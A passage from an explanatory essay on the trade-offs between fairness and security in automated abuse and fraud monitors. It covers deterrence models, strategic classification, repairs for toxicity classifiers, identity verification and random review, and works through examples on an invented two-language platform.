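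The argument holds only if the profiled group does respond less. With equal responses, total crime in the example would not change, and if the minority responded more strongly, profiling would reduce it. The sociologist Moskos, reviewing the book, found the argument intriguing in theory but doubted it in practice. *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling* (2021) suggests that the profiled group may respond more. It found that among drivers whom police stopped in Massachusetts and Tennessee, only African Americans drove more slowly in daylight, when officers can more easily see a driver's race. The study concerns speeding, and people may respond differently when they decide whether to carry drugs. For online abuse or fraud, an operator would have to measure the responses separately.

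Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, asked which rule minimises crime when people respond. In their basic model, the evidence depends on what someone did and not on their group. What deters a person is the difference that offending makes to their chance of punishment:

deterrence = (1 − miss rate) − FPR

A false positive weakens deterrence because someone who may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. The threshold that maximises the difference between a guilty person's chance of punishment and an innocent person's is the same for every group, whatever its base rate, so the rule that minimises crime has equal false-positive and miss rates across groups. A group's base rate helps to predict guilt, but no individual can change it, so punishing people partly for it does not reward them for behaving well. If behaviour is fixed, however, Jung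 and colleagues agree with Corbett-Davies and Goel that a single cut-off on estimated risk is the most accurate rule.

On the two-language platform, the single threshold gives a deterrence of 80 − 2, or 78 percentage points, in both languages. Separate thresholds raise it to 85 points in B and lower it to 64.3 in A. B's threshold deters best of the three, so an operator who cared only about deterrence would use it for everyone. The monitor would then raise about 9,980 false alarms, five times as many as with the single threshold. The theory supports equal error rates, but not necessarily low ones, because it considers only how to reduce crime.

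The assumption about evidence is also strong. Several of the monitors in earlier sections process some languages far worse than others, so the quality of their evidence depends on the group. Jung and colleagues found that in such cases their result holds only under further conditions.

### What it costs to copy a marker

People can respond to a monitor by changing how they look as well as what they do. Hardt and colleagues introduced the standard model of this in 2016, under the name strategic classification. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, restate it as follows. An operator publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then presents whichever features z maximise

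f(z) − c(x, z)

where c(x, z) is the cost of changing from x to z. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people change their features if they can win acceptance for less than 2.

A similar calculation applies to harmful senders on the two-language platform. If a sender gains G from each message that gets through, switching from B to A pays when

G × (miss rate in A − miss rate in B) > cost of switching

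With separate thresholds, the monitor misses 35% of harm in A and 5% in B. If G is 100, switching from B to A raises a sender's expected gain by 30, before subtracting the expense of switching. With the single threshold, both miss rates are 20%, so switching gains nothing.

If attackers can freely copy a group's marker, they all use the marker of the group with the highest miss rate, so only that miss rate matters. Suppose that group is A. The operator can flag slightly more in A and slightly less in B, keeping the total number of false alarms constant. Harm becomes harder to hide in A, so attackers do worse. The operator can repeat this until the two miss rates are equal, after which any further change would give attackers a better option. Equal miss rates are therefore the best policy against these attackers for a given number of false alarms. On this platform, equal miss rates also mean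 equal false-positive rates, because the content test works equally well in both languages.

Security and fairness also conflict when a monitor performs poorly in one language. For example, the larger Qwen3Guard missed far more hate in Hindi written in Latin letters than in English. An operator could close that gap by lowering the threshold for Hindi, but the guard separates hateful from harmless Hindi messages only slightly better than chance, so it would also flag most of the harmless ones. Serving both goals would require a better test for Hindi.

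Higher copying costs reduce the number of attackers who switch. On the platform, separate thresholds lose their small advantage in catches once more than five of the 100 harmful B senders switch to A. If switching costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, that maximum must be at least 600, or six times the value of a successful message, for no more than five to switch. Machine translation has made language far cheaper to copy than that. An operator might still prefer separate thresholds because they produce 377 fewer false alarms even after attackers switch, but would miss more harm.

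A marker that is expensive to copy can stay accurate, but honest people then bear the cost. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give the example of a score from 1 to 100, where people at 50 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of the value of acceptance. If the operator sets the bar at 52, people at 50 and 51 pay to reach it, but people at 49 don't, because it would cost them the full value of acceptance. The classifier makes no mistakes, but some people have to pay to be accepted even though they were already qualified.

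Now suppose each point is twice as hard for a second group to gain. For a qualified person in that group who starts at 50, reaching the cutoff would take more than acceptance is worth, so the classifier rejects them while accepting an equally qualified person from the first group. Account age or a long payment history could work this way in a fraud monitor. Both are hard for a fraudster to fake, but they are also harder for a recent immigrant to acquire than for someone who has used the same bank for 20 years. Braverman and Garg also constructed cases in which adding noise to the score made the outcome both fairer and more accurate, but only for a single feature.

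Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied a game in which the operator and the attacker both adapt fully. The attacker ends up imitating only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring the largest gains. The operator's best response is to vary a threshold on how much the attacker would gain, not on how unusual the behaviour looks. For a fraud monitor, this means examining large transfers to new recipients more closely than small ones, whoever sends them, so that an attacker can evade the rule only by accepting a smaller gain.

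### How six repairs compare

| Repair | Fairness | Accuracy | Resistance to adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the marker | Improves unless other clues replace it | Falls if the marker was informative | Removes the reward for copying it, but not for copying related clues |
| Train for the worst-served group | Narrows the largest gap | Usually falls slightly on average | Improves if that group's harm was being missed |
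| Train the model to ignore the marker | Reduces false flags but can add misses | Varies by task | Worsens if harm in one group becomes easier to hide |
| Set separate thresholds | Depends on what the operator equalises | Improves if base rates differ and stay fixed | Worsens if miss rates differ |
| Review at random | Gives everyone the same chance of review | Falls if risks differ and are known | Improves if getting caught is costly |
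| Verify users | Burdens people without credentials | Improves if few impostors pass | Lasts until attackers can buy credentials |

The newest measurements of the first three come from Ravuru and Srivastava, who tested repairs on about 269,000 online comments that annotators had marked for toxicity and for mentions of eight identities, such as a religion or a sexual orientation. They divided the test comments into 16 groups, a toxic and a non-toxic one for each identity, and reported accuracy in the worst group:

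| Method | Worst-group accuracy, BERT | Worst-group accuracy, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Erasing the markers inside the model | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| Discounting what a marker-only model can predict | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |

**Deleting the marker.** The second row shows a thorough form of deletion, which removes directions from the model's internal representation rather than words from the text, so that a simple classifier can no longer detect the markers there. Worst-group accuracy rises by 6 to 9 points, but BERT still misclassifies about a third of the comments in its worst group. Remaining clues to identity may cause some of these errors, but the test does not separate them from other causes. Erasure can also remove useful information. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from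 another, it lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points.

Retraining on balanced groups works best for improving accuracy on the worst-served group. It applies the idea behind HaloGuard's harmless translations to each identity, so that mentioning a group no longer predicts the label. For BERT, it raised worst-group accuracy by 12.9 points but reduced average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. That is about 1,600 extra mistakes per 100,000 comments, so a platform with few reviewers might hesitate to use it. The gain also helps against attackers only if the worst group was a toxic one, because an error in a non-toxic group is a false flag.

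**Training the model to ignore the marker.** The third row of the table shows a method related to the adversarial training that researchers proposed for African American English in 2020. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it with the identity-related markers their system had found, and then with a simple list of insults. With the identity-related markers, the classifier was more accurate on all eight groups of non-toxic comments and less accurate on all eight groups of toxic ones. It reduced over-flagging of people who mention an identity partly by missing more abuse aimed at them.

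Security researchers use the term "adversarial training" differently, to mean training a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it. This training needs the same class-by-class check, because the average result can improve while the model misses more cases in one class.

On the invented platform, separate thresholds exploit a difference in base rates and make the error rates unequal, but they can also correct a monitor whose scores mean different things in different languages. For example, the toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested scored harmless statements far lower in French than in Portuguese, and with one threshold for both languages it missed more hate in French. A lower threshold for French and a higher one for Portuguese would bring the miss rates closer together and make French less attractive to an attacker. This use of a group marker helps both fairness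 and security, so a rule against considering language at all would prevent a useful correction.

A claim that is hard to fake can be good evidence. In the earlier example of a chatbot that trusts lawyers, 1% of users were harmful, and when all the harmful users claimed to be lawyers, they made up 4.8% of self-described lawyers. Suppose the provider checks licences. Of the 20% of harmless users who are lawyers, 95% pass, while 2% of harmful users pass with someone else's credentials. The share of harmful users among those who pass falls to about 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends mostly on the percentage of harmful users who pass the check.

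Failing to verify is much weaker evidence. In the same example, the odds that an unverified user is harmful rise only from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 82, because most harmless users were never lawyers. A provider can reasonably give verified users more access, but it has little reason to treat everyone else as suspicious.

Verification is also less effective when it happens only once, at the start. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Sequential Strategic Screening* that passing several tests one after another never takes more effort than passing them all at once, and can take less, because a person can stop satisfying the first test after passing it. In their simplest example, the effort is 1.25 for sequential tests and 1.41 for simultaneous ones. A practical example is the sale of Claude accounts that had supposedly passed an identity check, since the person using such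 an account may not be the one who passed the check.

### Randomness and repeated attempts

Random review gives every group the same chance of selection and has no profile for attackers to learn. *Carnival Booth* found that it did slightly better than a profile that attackers had beaten. Press's square-root rule is a compromise that uses risk estimates but gives them less weight.

Geary and Gouk point out that, in theory, the best random classifier is never worse than the best fixed one, because a fixed classifier is a special case of a random one. The best random classifier is strictly better when the best fixed one still makes mistakes and there are two equally good fixed classifiers that people cannot game with the same change. If the operator picks between those two at random for each case, anyone who games one may face the other.

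However, a promise to randomize is hard to keep. Braverman and Garg show that once randomness has persuaded people not to game the system, the operator can do better by secretly returning to a fixed rule. If people expect the operator to do this, the promise no longer deters them from gaming the system.

The theory also assumes that each person tries once. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a random classifier judges an input correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it is right N times in a row is pᴺ, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless p is 1. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating an input. If a random monitor catches a particular message 80% of the time, the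 chance that it misses the message at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

They tested this on an image classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of each picture. As the number of attempts grew, the random version became less reliable than one that always used the same noise. For a second defence, fixing the noise lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%, which suggests that most of the protection came from something other than unpredictability. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, add that random combinations of classifiers can leak enough information for a patient attacker to make attacks look like ordinary traffic.

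These results count against random verdicts, but not against random review with consequences. Suppose a platform sends a random 8% of messages to a careful reviewer and bans an account after one confirmed harmful message. If the reviewer always recognises harm, an account that sends 50 harmful messages has a 98.5% chance of being banned (1 − 0.92⁵⁰). Repetition now works against the attacker, because each attempt risks the account. If attackers can freely open new accounts, however, repetition favours them again. Random review therefore depends on how hard it is to start again, just as the airport's random searches depend on arresting anyone who is carrying a bomb.

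### The case for keeping informative markers

The case for using a group marker is strongest when reviewers are scarce, base rates really differ and attackers do not adapt. The two-language platform, with its single threshold, flags about 2,150 messages, 278 of them in B. If its reviewers can read only 278 flags, they find about 20 harmful messages by choosing at random and 80 by reading only the flags in B. Using the marker lets the same staff protect four times as many victims, and an operator who ignores it has to justify leaving the other 60 unprotected.

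This result holds even if some harmful senders adapt by moving from B to A. Reviewers who read the B flags first, and fill any spare time with flags from A, find fewer harmful messages as more senders move. But they still find more than reviewers who choose at random until about 81 of the 100 harmful B senders have moved. In the earlier comparison, the separate thresholds lost their advantage in catches after only five had moved. The advantage lasts longer here because the content test is the same in both languages and the marker only sets the order of review. If all 100 move, reviewers who read the B flags first find about six harmful messages, compared with 20 for random choice.

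Many fraudsters and abusive users do not adapt, because they do not know how the monitor works, cannot tell why it caught them, or would find it too much trouble to change. The airport profile did far better than random selection against attackers who had not tested it. Giving up that advantage to guard against a few sophisticated groups could let many ordinary attackers through.

Fairness counts against the B-first policy. Under it, reviewers read messages from 2% of the harmless people who write in B and from none of those who write in A, assuming one message each. Under random choice, the rate is about 0.26% for both groups. Whether the extra catches justify this difference depends largely on what a review involves. A policy that is defensible when a review means a few seconds of a reviewer's attention may be indefensible when it means a suspended account or a call to the police.

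The efficiency argument also needs evidence that operators rarely have. The base rates must come from cases that reviewers checked independently of the monitor's flags. Reviewers could get these cases from a small random sample of flagged and unflagged messages in each language, and repeating the sample would reveal when harmful senders had begun to switch languages. The Texas searches show why this check matters, because troopers searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers even though equal treatment would apparently have been no less efficient.
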